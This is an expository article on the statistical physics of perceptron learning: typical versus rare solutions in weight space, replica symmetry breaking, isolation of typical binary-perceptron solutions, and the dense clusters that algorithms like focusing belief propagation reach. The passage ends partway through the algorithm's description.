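# Typical and Rare Solutions in Neural Network Weight Space and Behaviour off the Training Distribution

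## What makes a fitted solution typical or rare?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers, or labels, on a set of training examples. Many settings of the weights usually achieve this, and two settings that produce the same outputs on every training example can still produce different outputs on other inputs.

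Physicists began counting these settings in the late 1980s, using methods they had developed for spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random signs. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) traces the work to Elizabeth Gardner's papers of 1987 and 1988. Most exact results concern the perceptron, a single unit that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum. In the binary perceptron, every weight is +1 or −1. In the spherical perceptron, the weights are real numbers whose squares add up to N, the number of weights, so the weight vector lies on a sphere.

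### A perceptron with three weights

Each point in a network's weight space is one complete setting of its weights. For a binary perceptron with three weights, each +1 or −1, the weight space has eight points, the corners of a cube. A solution is a setting that classifies every training example correctly. Suppose the training examples are the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, −1), both with the correct label +1. The first input eliminates the four corners with two or more negative weights, and the second eliminates (−, +, +). Three solutions remain, (+, +, +), (+, +, −) and (+, −, +). For larger networks, where a perfect fit is often impractical, "solution" can also mean any setting that reaches a stated low training loss, a numerical measure of error.

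The other basic terms all have a value in this small case.

| Term | Meaning | With three weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flat measure | The probability distribution that gives every solution, or every equal volume of solutions, the same weight | Each solution has probability 1/3 |
| Entropy | The logarithm of the number (or volume) of solutions, divided by the number of weights | ln 3 / 3, about 0.37 |
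| Overlap, q | The dot product of two weight vectors divided by N: 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones | (+, +, −) and (+, −, +) have q = −1/3 |
| Hamming distance | The number of weights at which two binary settings differ; as a fraction of N it equals (1 − q)/2 | The same pair differs at 2 weights of 3 |
| Cluster | A group of solutions connected by small changes of weights that keep the training data fitted | All three, since one flip leads from (+, +, +) to either of the others |
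| Constraint density, α | The number of training examples divided by the number of weights | 2/3 |
| Margin, κ | The least value that label × weighted sum / √N must reach on every example | At κ = 1 only (+, +, +) qualifies |

The solution with the largest margin is the only one of its kind here, and both of the others are its immediate neighbours. Three corners of a cube prove nothing, but a similar pattern appears in large perceptrons. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, shows that the entropy falls as the required margin rises, so that solutions with a larger margin are exponentially fewer, and that they lie closer to one another. (In the symmetric binary perceptron, a variant that is easier to analyse, κ has another meaning: it is the half-width of a band around zero in which every scaled sum must fall.)

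What counts as a "small change" in the definition of a cluster depends on the problem. For logical satisfiability problems, Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) connect configurations by single-variable flips in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*. For perceptrons, Gong and Li count two solutions as adjacent if they differ in at most a fixed small fraction of the weights. A solution with no other solution within that distance is a cluster of one and is usually called isolated.

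The constraint density α controls how much of weight space fits the data. With random inputs and random labels, which physicists call the storage setting, solutions exist only below a sharp threshold in α. At zero margin, the threshold is 2 for the spherical perceptron and about 0.833 for the binary one. Krauth and Mézard predicted the binary value in 1989, and Gong and Li report that mathematicians have now proved it.

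Random labels leave nothing to predict, so studying behaviour on new data requires the teacher-student model. In this model a perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, labels the inputs, and a second perceptron, the student, has to fit those labels. A solution always exists, because the teacher is one. In the three-weight case, suppose the teacher is (+, +, −), which outputs +1 on both training inputs. The student (+, −, +) also fits both, but on the new input (1, 2, −2) it outputs −1 where the teacher outputs +1. Adding training examples rules out such students. According to Zecchina and Perrupato, the teacher is the only solution left in the large binary model once α reaches about 1.25.

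### Why a small difference in entropy decides the matter

Suppose a network with 1,000 weights has two kinds of solution, one with an entropy of 0.30 per weight and the other with 0.25. There are then e^300 solutions of the first kind and e^250 of the second, a ratio of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. A computer drawing a billion solutions a second from the flat measure would take about 160,000 years, on average, to find one of the second kind. With 10,000 weights and the same entropies, the ratio becomes e^500, or about 10^217.

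In the physics of learning, a typical solution is of the kind that a draw from the flat measure gives with probability close to one, and a rare solution is of a kind that typical ones exponentially outnumber. The literature also calls typical solutions "dominant" and rare ones "atypical" or "subdominant". Rare solutions can still be numerous. For example, e^250 is about 10^108, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But rare solutions barely affect an average, so the mean test error over all solutions under the flat measure is the test error of the typical ones, however well or badly the rare ones do.

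A training set can also be typical or rare. Each random example eliminates half of the settings of a binary perceptron on average, so the average number of solutions is 2^N × 2^(−αN), which stays above one until α reaches 1. Yet solutions disappear at α = 0.833. Between these two values of α, nearly every training set has no solution, and a few exceptional sets with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average up. Physicists therefore average the logarithm of the number of solutions, which in a large system is nearly the same for almost every training set. Malatesta gives the general relation that the logarithm of the average is an upper bound on the average of the logarithm, and this bound can be far too high. Most entropies in the physics literature are averages of the logarithm, and they describe typical solutions of typical training sets.

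### Typical under which measure?

The flat measure is a convention that comes from physics and doesn't involve a learning algorithm. If each setting of the weights has an energy equal to its number of training errors, a physical system with those energies would have some distribution over the settings at each temperature. Zecchina and Perrupato note that as the temperature falls to zero, this becomes the flat distribution over all solutions.

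Changing the measure over weights can change which solutions are typical. With 1,000 binary weights and no training data, settings with 500 positive weights outnumber those with 600 by about 500 million to one. A flat measure counts every setting equally, so it favours the first group by the same ratio. Suppose the flat measure is replaced with a prior, a distribution chosen in advance, in which each weight is positive with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. Each setting with 600 positive weights is then 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17, times as probable as each setting with 500. As a group, the settings with 600 positive weights become about 750 million times as probable as those with 500. In general, the typical kind of solution is the one with the largest sum, per weight, of entropy and the logarithm of its prior probability, so a claim that some solutions are typical is incomplete without the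 prior.

Physicists also change the measure on purpose, to study solutions that are too rare to show up under the flat one. The main tool is local entropy, the logarithm of the number of solutions within a given distance of a reference point, divided by the number of weights. Some calculations count only the solutions at exactly that distance, which usually makes little difference in a large system. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a measure that makes each solution's probability proportional to its number of neighbours at a chosen distance, raised to a power y. At y = 0 this is the flat measure. In the three-weight perceptron, (+, +, +) has two neighbours one flip away and the other two solutions have one each, so their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at y = 1. At y = 10, (+, +, +) has more than 99% of the probability. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (2026) studies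 connected solutions differently, using a statistical ensemble of whole paths of solutions instead of single points.

For networks with several layers, even the flat measure is ambiguous because it depends on the coordinates. A hidden unit of the common ReLU type passes positive sums through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones therefore moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that such rescalings can alter the curvature of the loss around a solution arbitrarily. A region that is wide in one set of coordinates may therefore be narrow in another, and volume has no meaning until someone fixes the coordinates. The binary perceptron avoids this problem because its solutions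 are corners of a cube, which can be counted without any notion of volume. This is one reason its results are so clean, and also a reason to be careful when applying them to other networks.

### Replica symmetry and its breaking

Entropy measures how many solutions there are, but not how they are arranged. To study the arrangement, physicists draw two solutions of the same training problem independently from the flat measure, record their overlap, and repeat this many times. In a large system, the histogram of these overlaps often narrows to one or more spikes.

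A single spike means that nearly every pair of solutions is at the same distance, which is called replica symmetry. Two spikes mean that the solutions fall into separate clusters, which is called one-step replica symmetry breaking. Pairs from the same cluster have the higher overlap, and pairs from different clusters have the lower one. More spikes mean that there are clusters within clusters, and a continuous range of overlaps means that this nesting goes on without end, as *Replica symmetry breaking at arbitrary depth* (2026) explains.

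The name comes from the calculation. To average the logarithm of Z, the number of solutions, physicists use the identity ⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Z^n⟩ − 1)/n as n goes to 0, where the angle brackets denote an average over training sets. For a whole number n, Z^n counts the ways to choose one solution for each of n copies, or replicas, of the network, all with the same training set. The average of Z^n is manageable, and it depends on the overlaps between pairs of replicas. Physicists then extrapolate from whole numbers down to zero, a step that has not been proved valid in general. Mathematicians use the word more literally. *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (2026) uses "replica" to mean an independent sample from the distribution under study. The simplest assumption is that every pair of replicas has the same overlap, and replica symmetry is broken where that assumption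 fails.

Whether the replica-symmetric assumption fails has much to do with the shape of the solution set. Each training example restricts a spherical perceptron to half of the sphere, and when the margin is zero or positive, the region that satisfies all the examples is convex and therefore connected. Malatesta notes that the replica-symmetric calculation gives correct results there. The solutions of a binary perceptron are corners of a cube, and moving from one to another may require passing through corners that misclassify some of the data. The solution set can therefore be disconnected, in which case the assumption may fail.

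In the extreme case, frozen one-step replica symmetry breaking, each typical solution is isolated and far from all the others. The histogram of overlaps can fail to show this. If there are e^100 isolated solutions, two independent draws pick the same one with probability e^−100, so the spike at overlap 1 is too small to observe. The histogram then has only one visible spike, just as under replica symmetry. Detecting freezing requires fixing a typical solution and counting the others at each distance from it, a calculation that Huang and Kabashima first carried out for the binary perceptron in 2014.

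### Ordinary test data and unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary test data are new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. Off-distribution inputs come from a different one, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs must label night-time ones. In the perceptron literature, "generalisation" nearly always refers to ordinary test data. Zecchina and Perrupato define it as accuracy on unseen data points, and in their perceptron models every input has independent Gaussian entries.

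The teacher-student model shows how much a network's error can change when the input distribution changes. If a teacher and student are binary perceptrons with 1,000 weights and differ at 50 of them, their overlap is 0.9. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability that the two disagree is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. This is about 26/180, or 14%, whichever 50 weights differ. If the inputs are instead zero everywhere except at those 50 positions, the student's sum is the teacher's with the sign reversed, so the student is always wrong. If the inputs are zero at those 50 positions and vary everywhere else, the two sums are equal and the student is always right. The error on Gaussian test inputs is 14% in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict either result.

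To work out whether typical or rare solutions determine what a network does on unfamiliar inputs, we first need to know which solutions are most numerous. Counting gives a definite answer once the measure and the training data are fixed. In the binary perceptron, isolated solutions are the most numerous.

Counting solutions cannot show which ones training reaches. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) stresses that optimisation algorithms have their own biases. Apart from special cases such as very slow simulated annealing (a random search that gradually becomes less tolerant of errors), they don't sample all solutions evenly. In the binary perceptron, successful algorithms end in rare, dense clusters. A rival idea for deep networks, the volume hypothesis, is that most of the weight-space volume with low training loss already belongs to networks that predict new data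 well, so training would not need to find rare solutions.

Neither the number of solutions of a given kind nor their test error is enough to predict what they do on unfamiliar inputs. For example, two students can each differ from the teacher at 50 weights, be equally typical and have the same 14% error on ordinary test data. If their 50 wrong weights are in different places, there are inputs on which one student is always right and the other always wrong.

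## What do most solutions of a binary perceptron look like?

In a binary perceptron with random data, nearly every solution is isolated, meaning that a fixed fraction of the weights must change at once to reach another solution. Physicists predicted this with the replica method, and mathematicians later proved it. The isolation results from the opposing effects of two simple quantities, which are easy to calculate in a variant of the model.

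### Gardner's method

Elizabeth Gardner treated learning as a counting problem. Let Θ be 1 if its argument is zero or positive, and 0 otherwise. For inputs x_μ with labels y_μ, the number of solutions of a binary perceptron is

Z = Σ_w ∏_μ Θ( y_μ (w · x_μ)/√N − κ ).

The sum runs over all 2^N settings of the weights, and the product runs over all αN training examples. The product is 1 if w fits every example with margin κ, and 0 otherwise. For the spherical perceptron, an integral over the sphere replaces the sum. The result, called the Gardner volume, is the fraction of the sphere that fits the data.

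The entropy is the average of ln Z over random data, divided by N. The replica method expresses it through the overlap q between two typical solutions. For zero margin, and with the same q for every pair, the formula that Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, give becomes

s(α) = −q̂(1 − q)/2 + ⟨ln[2 cosh(t√q̂)]⟩ + α⟨ln Φ(t√(q/(1 − q)))⟩.

Here t is a standard Gaussian variable, the angle brackets are averages over t, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. The auxiliary variable q̂ controls the overlap, and both q and q̂ take the values where the derivatives of the expression are zero. Without data, q and q̂ are both zero and the entropy is ln 2, as expected for 2^N settings.

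The data enter only through the term with α. On a new input, the weighted sums of the existing solutions have a common part, with variance q, and an individual part, with variance 1 − q, so Φ(t√(q/(1 − q))) is the fraction of existing solutions that classify the new example correctly. If q = 0, this fraction is always 1/2, and each example lowers ln Z by ln 2, or 0.693. If q = 0.5, the fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1, so each example lowers ln Z by 1 on average. Similar solutions tend to misclassify the same examples, so randomly labelled examples eliminate solutions faster as the overlap grows. This is why the solutions run out at α = 0.833, although the average of Z stays above one until α = 1.

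As long as a solution exists, Z is at least 1, so ln Z can't be negative. In 1989 Krauth and Mézard therefore placed the capacity, the largest α at which solutions exist, at the point where the entropy reaches zero. Gardner and Derrida had already tried the replica calculation on the binary perceptron, but according to Aubin and colleagues their result contradicted the simple upper bound of 1 on the capacity.

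The solutions of a binary perceptron are still far apart when they disappear at capacity. Huang, Wong and Kabashima (2013), in *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem*, calculate that at α = 0.82, just below capacity, two typical solutions differ in about 22% of their weights. In a spherical perceptron, by contrast, solutions get closer together as α rises and disappear when the distance between them reaches zero.

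### How much of the capacity result is proved

The replica method doesn't provide a proof, and for a long time mathematicians could prove little about the value 0.833. In the late 1990s, Kim and Roche, and separately Talagrand, showed only that the capacity of the binary perceptron (which mathematicians usually call the Ising perceptron) is bounded away from 0 and 1.

A few exceptional training sets dominate the average of Z, because the average of all the solutions, taken weight by weight, is usually not zero and varies between training sets. Ding and Sun got around this problem in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) by fixing an approximation to that average solution before counting. They proved that below α = 0.833 a solution exists with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero as N grows. Xu's *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) provided the result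 needed to raise this probability to one. Huang gave the matching upper bound in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024), and also cites an unconditional upper bound of 0.847 from the same year.

Both halves of the proof relied on an unproved assumption. Ding and Sun assumed that an explicit function of one variable has its maximum at zero, and Huang assumed something similar about a function of two variables. Plots supported both assumptions, but a plot can miss a narrow peak. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) offers a computer-assisted verification of both assumptions and gives the constant as 0.83307860. It describes itself as a "proof claim" and covers only zero margin. Nobody in this literature seems to doubt the number, but a complete proof at zero margin depends on numerical verification of this kind being correct.

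### A version that can be solved by hand

Aubin and colleagues introduced the symmetric binary perceptron because the average of its solutions doesn't change with the inputs. A weight setting w is a solution if (w · x_μ)/√N lies between −κ and κ for every input x_μ. The model has no labels, and whenever w is a solution, −w is too, so the average of all solutions is exactly zero.

For any fixed w and a random Gaussian input, the scaled sum z is a standard Gaussian variable. It lands inside the band with probability P = P(|z| ≤ κ). The αN inputs are independent, so w satisfies all of them with probability P^(αN), and the expected number of solutions is

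⟨Z⟩ = 2^N × P^(αN).

The probability that at least one solution exists can't exceed the expected number of solutions. If ⟨Z⟩ shrinks to zero as N grows, there are almost certainly no solutions. This happens when ln 2 + α ln P is negative, that is, when α exceeds

α_c = ln 2 / (−ln P).

At κ = 1, P is 0.6827 and the capacity is 0.6931/0.3817, or about 1.82. The capacity rises steeply with the width of the band, from about 0.72 at κ = 0.5 to about 14.9 at κ = 2.

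So far this is only an upper bound, because a few exceptional training sets could produce a large average, as they do in the ordinary binary perceptron. To rule this out, Aubin and colleagues calculated the average of Z², which counts pairs of solutions, because the probability that a solution exists is at least ⟨Z⟩²/⟨Z²⟩. Most pairs of settings have an overlap close to zero, which makes their scaled sums nearly independent. If these pairs account for most of ⟨Z²⟩, then ⟨Z²⟩ is only a constant factor larger than ⟨Z⟩². Aubin and colleagues showed that they do for every α below α_c, given an assumption about the shape of one function.

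The replica method gives the same answer. Two typical solutions of the symmetric model have q = 0, so every new input eliminates the same fraction, 1 − P, of the remaining solutions. Averaging the number of solutions therefore gives the same result as averaging its logarithm.

But symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this. Aubin and colleagues also studied the opposite constraint, in which every scaled sum must lie outside the band. With that constraint, the simple count gives the right capacity only for κ below about 0.817. For wider bands, replica symmetry breaks, and they could only estimate the capacity.

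### Why typical solutions are isolated

Let w be a solution of the symmetric perceptron, and suppose we flip a fraction d of its weights. The number of ways to do this is about e^(N H(d)), where

H(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d).

For small d, H(d) is roughly d ln(1/d). Flipping more weights gives more candidates, so H(d) is the entropy gained by moving away from w.

The cost is that every candidate has to satisfy all αN constraints again. Each flip changes a scaled sum by an amount of order 1/√N, with a random sign. The changes from dN flips add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total has a standard deviation of about 2√d. A constraint breaks if its sum was within about that distance of the edge of the band and moved outwards. The probability p(d) of a break is therefore proportional to √d, and at κ = 1 it is about 0.57√d. The expected number of solutions at distance d from w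 is

exp{ N [ H(d) + α ln(1 − p(d)) ] }.

When d is small, √d is much larger than d ln(1/d), so the loss exceeds the gain. This is true for every positive α, because reducing α only reduces the distance at which the two balance. The table gives the values per weight at α = 1 and κ = 1.

| Fraction of weights flipped, d | Gain, H(d) | Cost, −α ln(1 − p(d)) | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0057 | −0.0047 |
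| 0.001 | 0.0079 | 0.0180 | −0.0101 |
| 0.01 | 0.0560 | 0.0582 | −0.0022 |
| 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.135 | +0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.382 | +0.311 |

A negative number in the last column means that the expected number of solutions at that distance shrinks exponentially with N. The column crosses zero at d of about 0.011, so any other solution differs from a typical solution in at least about 1.1% of the weights. At α = 0.5 this minimum distance is about 0.14%. The value at d = 0.5 equals the entropy of the whole problem, since nearly all other solutions differ from w in about half of the weights.

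The same calculation works for a single flip. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 inputs, one flip breaks about 18 constraints on average, and the probability that it breaks none is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Since there are only 1,000 weights to flip, the expected number of solutions one flip away is about 0.000015. In a network with N weights, one flip breaks about 0.57α√N constraints on average. The probability of breaking none falls as e^(−0.57α√N), much faster than the number of possible flips grows.

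This behaviour depends on every constraint involving every weight. In random satisfiability problems, which physicists study with the same methods, each constraint involves only a fixed number of variables. Flipping one variable affects only a few constraints and has a reasonable chance of breaking none of them. Typical solutions can therefore have many neighbours, and they freeze only when the constraint density is high enough, whereas typical solutions of the binary perceptron freeze as soon as α is above zero.

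### From one chosen solution to typical solutions

The argument above has a gap. It chooses a solution w first and then draws random inputs that w satisfies, which mathematicians call the planted model. But a typical solution is defined in the opposite order, by drawing the inputs first and then picking a solution from the flat measure.

The two procedures produce training sets with different probabilities. A training set with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to appear in the planted model. If the number of solutions varied enormously between training sets, the planted model would mostly produce those with unusually many, and its solutions might look quite different from typical solutions.

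In the symmetric perceptron, the number of solutions, Z, varies little between training sets relative to its average, ⟨Z⟩. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, proved that Z/⟨Z⟩ approaches a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is Gaussian) and calculated the mean and variance. At α = 1 and κ = 1, their formula puts Z between 0.70 and 1.30 times its average for about two-thirds of training sets. With 1,000 weights, that average is about 10^135. Because Z varies so little, anything that is almost certain in the planted model is also almost certain for a typical solution.

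Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, had proved isolation slightly earlier by a different method. They showed that ln Z differs from its expected value by no more than about ln N, which allows Z to vary by a power of N. This weaker result is enough because the probability that a planted solution has a close neighbour falls faster than any power of N. Their theorem rules out other solutions up to the distance at which the number of candidates balances the low probability that each is a solution. It assumes that the function used to compute the table has only one turning point between d = 0 and d = 1/2. Abbe and colleagues proved that assumption, so isolation in the symmetric model is now proved unconditionally.

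### What the physicists had predicted

Krauth and Mézard's 1989 calculation implied that typical solutions of the ordinary binary perceptron lie in tiny, widely separated clusters. Here "tiny" means that each cluster's entropy per weight goes to zero as the number of weights N grows. This leaves open whether a cluster contains one solution or, say, e^√N of them.

In 2013, Huang and colleagues counted pairs of solutions at each distance. They found a range of short distances at which pairs are exponentially fewer than single solutions, so nearly every solution must lack a partner at those distances. They also argued that, for every positive α, the entropy of pairs falls infinitely steeply as the distance increases from zero. This comes from the same square root as in the symmetric model.

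Huang and colleagues compared the replica curves with a message-passing algorithm, which estimates the number of pairs for one particular training set. They tested networks of 501 weights at four values of α between about 0.2 and 0.8, with 20 random training sets for each, and the results agreed well with the replica calculation. But when α is below 0.5, the shortest distance between typical solutions is about 0.001 or less. This is less than one flip in a network of 501 weights, so isolation at low α is a property of very large perceptrons. Huang and colleagues note that solutions may not be strictly isolated when N is finite, and that this could help simple search methods in small networks.

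In 2014, Huang and Kabashima counted the solutions around a fixed typical solution. According to Perkins and Xu, the work of 2013 and 2014 led to the conjecture that every cluster contains exactly one solution. Aubin and colleagues instead thought that clusters in the symmetric model contained many solutions, but too few to give a positive entropy per weight. The theorems of 2021 settled the question in favour of single solutions.

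The ordinary binary perceptron case took longer to prove, because the number of solutions is typically exponentially smaller than the average number, and the planted model can't be used as directly. Gong and Li's 2026 preprint contains a proof for a general class of perceptrons. According to *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026), this proof covers the ordinary binary perceptron at every margin and every positive α.

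The entropy formula gives the right capacity for these scattered points even though it assumes replica symmetry. Aubin and colleagues explain this by showing that frozen one-step replica symmetry breaking gives exactly the same entropy, with all of it coming from the number of clusters and none from their size.

### Isolated does not mean that all solutions are alone

These theorems are all about typical solutions. In the example with 1,000 weights, the expected number of other solutions one weight flip away from a given solution is only 0.000015. Across 10^135 solutions, that still gives about 10^130 pairs of adjacent solutions on average. In *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) showed, apart from one numerical step, that exponentially many pairs of solutions exist at arbitrarily small fractional distances when α is low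 enough.

Typical solutions have been compared to the holes of a golf course, because they are tiny and nothing around them indicates where they are. Several simple learning algorithms easily find atypical solutions, even though one would expect any search to fail on such a landscape.

### When a teacher supplies the labels

In the teacher-student model the teacher always remains a solution, so the question becomes how long the other solutions last.

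Solutions last longer as examples are added when a teacher provides the labels than when the labels are random. Suppose that a fraction f of the remaining solutions outputs +1 on a new input. If the teacher was drawn at random from all 2^N weight settings, it is indistinguishable from the other solutions given the training data, so the correct label is +1 with probability f. When most solutions agree, they are therefore usually right. The expected fall in ln Z from the new example is −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f), which is at most ln 2. When typical solutions have an overlap of 0.5, the average fall is 0.5, compared with 1 for random labels.

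A count like the one for the symmetric perceptron gives an upper limit on how long the other solutions can last. A student that differs from the teacher at a fraction d of the weights agrees with it on a Gaussian input with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ = arccos(1 − 2d) is the angle between them in radians. The expected number of such students that fit all αN examples is

exp{ N [ H(d) + α ln(1 − θ/π) ] }.

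Once α exceeds about 1.45, this number shrinks to zero at every distance, and the teacher is almost certainly the only solution. The actual threshold is lower, because this number is again an average over training sets, and exceptional sets inflate it. The replica calculation averages the logarithm of the number instead and gives a threshold near 1.25, the value that Zecchina and Perrupato give.

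A typical solution's overlap with the teacher jumps to 1 at α = 1.25 instead of approaching it gradually. In the replica calculation, a typical student just below this threshold has an overlap of only about 0.70. It differs from the teacher at about 15% of the weights and misclassifies about 26% of new Gaussian inputs. At the threshold, the entropy of these students reaches zero and they disappear, just as the solutions for random labels do at α = 0.833. Only the teacher remains, so the test error of a typical solution drops from 26% to zero.

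Below the threshold, typical solutions are isolated here too. The proof is easier than with random labels because the teacher-student model is planted by construction, so there is no second procedure to compare it with. For small d, θ/π is about 0.64√d, so for every positive α the penalty for moving away from the teacher again exceeds the gain at short distances. The teacher is therefore isolated, and so is a typical student, because the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from any other draw from the flat measure.

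## If most solutions are isolated, what do learning algorithms find?

Learning algorithms find rare solutions that lie in dense clusters. Physicists inferred this from computer experiments and replica calculations, and mathematicians have since proved that at low constraint densities such a cluster exists and an efficient algorithm can reach it. It is less clear whether the clusters also explain why algorithms fail at constraint densities well below the point where solutions run out.

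### Algorithms that should have failed

*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four algorithms that fit random labels in large networks, in a time that grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. They do so even though fitting a binary perceptron is intractable in the worst case and isolated solutions suggest that random data should be hard too. Reinforced belief propagation and reinforced max-sum, which repeatedly update probability estimates for each weight, work up to α of about 0.74 and 0.75. SBPI and CP+R are much cruder but still reach about 0.69, against a capacity of 0.833. SBPI takes one example at a time, gives each weight a small number of hidden internal states and changes the weight using only information available at that weight.

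Baldassi and colleagues then started from a solution found by SBPI and flipped one weight at a time at random, keeping only flips that led to another solution. These walks reached distances proportional to N, and the number of solutions along the way grew exponentially with N. From a typical solution, no single flip would have led to another solution. In the teacher-student model, the estimated number of solutions near the teacher agreed with the theory of typical solutions, but the estimated number near a solution found by an algorithm did not.

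### Weighting solutions by their neighbours

To study such solutions by calculation, Baldassi and colleagues introduced the measure, mentioned in the first section, that favours solutions with many neighbours. With 𝒩(w, d) for the number of solutions at distance d from w, it is

P(w) ∝ 𝒩(w, d)^y.

They then calculated the average local entropy under this measure. The parameter y sets how much a solution's neighbours count relative to the number of solutions of its kind. Suppose one kind of solution has an entropy of 0.30 and a local entropy of 0.02 at some distance, and a rarer kind has 0.05 and 0.12. Their total weights are e^(N(0.30 + 0.02y)) and e^(N(0.05 + 0.12y)), so the rarer kind dominates once y exceeds 2.5. At distances so short that typical solutions have no neighbours, any positive y excludes them.

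Raising y concentrates the measure on fewer solutions. At some value of y, which depends on α and d, the entropy of these solutions reaches zero. Above that value, the replica-symmetric calculation gives a negative entropy, which is impossible, so Baldassi and colleagues used the value at which the entropy is zero. The densest neighbourhoods correspond to infinite y, so they think the local entropies they calculated are probably underestimates.

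For every α below capacity, the calculation gives a positive local entropy at all sufficiently short distances. Near d = 0, the curves for different α almost coincide with the curve for α = 0, where there are no data and every setting is a solution. "Dense" here means that the curves nearly coincide in this way, which is a demanding condition because even a small gap between them excludes most settings. A network of 10,000 weights has roughly e^560 settings at d = 0.01, an entropy of 0.056 per weight. If the local entropy were 0.055, only about one in 22,000 of those settings would be a solution. For the symmetric perceptron, the 2019 replica calculation by Baldassi and colleagues indicates that the gap falls to zero exponentially fast as the distance shrinks, so that in a finite network nearly every setting close to the centre fits the data.

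The dense region shrinks as α grows, and the calculation breaks down at α of about 0.77. Below that value, the local entropy rises steadily with distance until it meets the entropy of typical solutions. Above it, the local entropy falls over an intermediate range of distances, where the result is inconsistent because some solutions around a centre become as close to one another as they are to the centre. Any of exponentially many solutions could then serve as a centre, but the calculation allows only a few. Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the dense cores belong to one huge connected structure below 0.77, which breaks into separate pieces above it.

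### How a solution can have so many neighbours

The previous section showed that moving away from a typical solution loses more than it gains, because some of its scaled sums are always close to the edge of the allowed band. This does not apply to a solution whose sums are all away from the edge.

In the symmetric perceptron with α = 1 and κ = 1, some solutions keep every sum between −0.7 and 0.7. Their entropy is only 0.03 per weight, compared with 0.31 for typical solutions, so with 1,000 weights typical solutions outnumber them by more than 10^121 to one. Flipping one weight shifts each sum by only about 0.06, and a sum at 0.7 must move by 0.3 to break its constraint. A flip therefore breaks about 0.00001 constraints on average, compared with 18 for a typical solution. There is about a 99% probability that all 1,000 single flips lead to other solutions. For flips of 1% of the weights,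 the choice of which weights to flip adds 0.056 per weight to the entropy of nearby solutions in both cases. The constraints subtract only about 0.006 from it, compared with 0.058 around a typical solution.

In *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023), Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues study this construction in general. They take a typical solution of a stricter problem, with a narrower band, and count the solutions of the original problem around it. The typical solutions of the stricter problem are isolated from one another, but each has exponentially many solutions of the original problem around it. For small α, and under an assumption about how much the entropy varies between training sets, they prove a formula for the local entropy that amounts to the calculation above. For the ordinary binary perceptron, Zecchina and Perrupato use replica calculations to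 describe a similar arrangement, in which small clusters form around high-margin solutions and merge into the large structure that algorithms reach.

### Why simulated annealing gets stuck

Very slow simulated annealing would sample every solution with equal probability, so it would almost always end at an isolated one. In practice it rarely reaches one, because it first gets trapped in one of exponentially many local minima, which are weight settings with a few errors that no small change can remove.

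The reweighted measure suggests running several copies of the network as a remedy. For a whole number y, 𝒩(w, d)^y counts the ways to choose y solutions around w, with repetition allowed, so favouring solutions with many neighbours is equivalent to running y copies on the same data, all attracted to a common centre. The copies can spread out in a dense cluster, but at an isolated solution they would have to coincide.

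Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, tested this with three copies at α = 0.3. They lowered the temperature and strengthened the attraction together, so that the copies explored the landscape at finer and finer scales. The number of steps needed to find a solution grew as about N^1.7 with the attraction, where N is the number of weights, and exponentially without it. At 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give about 400,000 steps with attraction and 3 billion without, and the version without attraction solved none of the problems of that size in a reasonable time.

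An earlier method, entropy-driven Monte Carlo, uses no copies and maximises the local entropy itself. Baldassi and colleagues report that it avoids local minima up to α of at least about 0.65, even when it accepts only changes that don't reduce the local entropy. These experiments are good evidence that the choice of objective matters, since the search method is much the same in both cases.

### Focusing belief propagation, step by step

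Belief propagation estimates the magnetisation of each weight, which is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. On its own it describes an average over far-apart solutions, and it does not settle on any one of them. Focusing belief propagation, which Baldassi and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds the effect of the attracted copies:

1. Start with nearly neutral estimates for all weights and a weak attraction γ between the copies.
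2. For each example and each weight, calculate a message: how strongly the example favours +1 or −1 for that weight, given the current estimates of the others.
3. For each weight, combine the messages from all examples with an extra message that represents the other y − 1 copies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the messages stop changing.
5. Set each weight to the sign of its magnetisation. If the result fits all the data, stop. Otherwise increase γ and y and return to step 2.

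Because all copies solve the same problem, the algorithm assumes that their messages are identical and simulates only one of them. If m is a weight's magnetisation without the extra message, the extra message is

tanh γ × tanh[(y − 1) tanh⁻¹(m tanh γ)].

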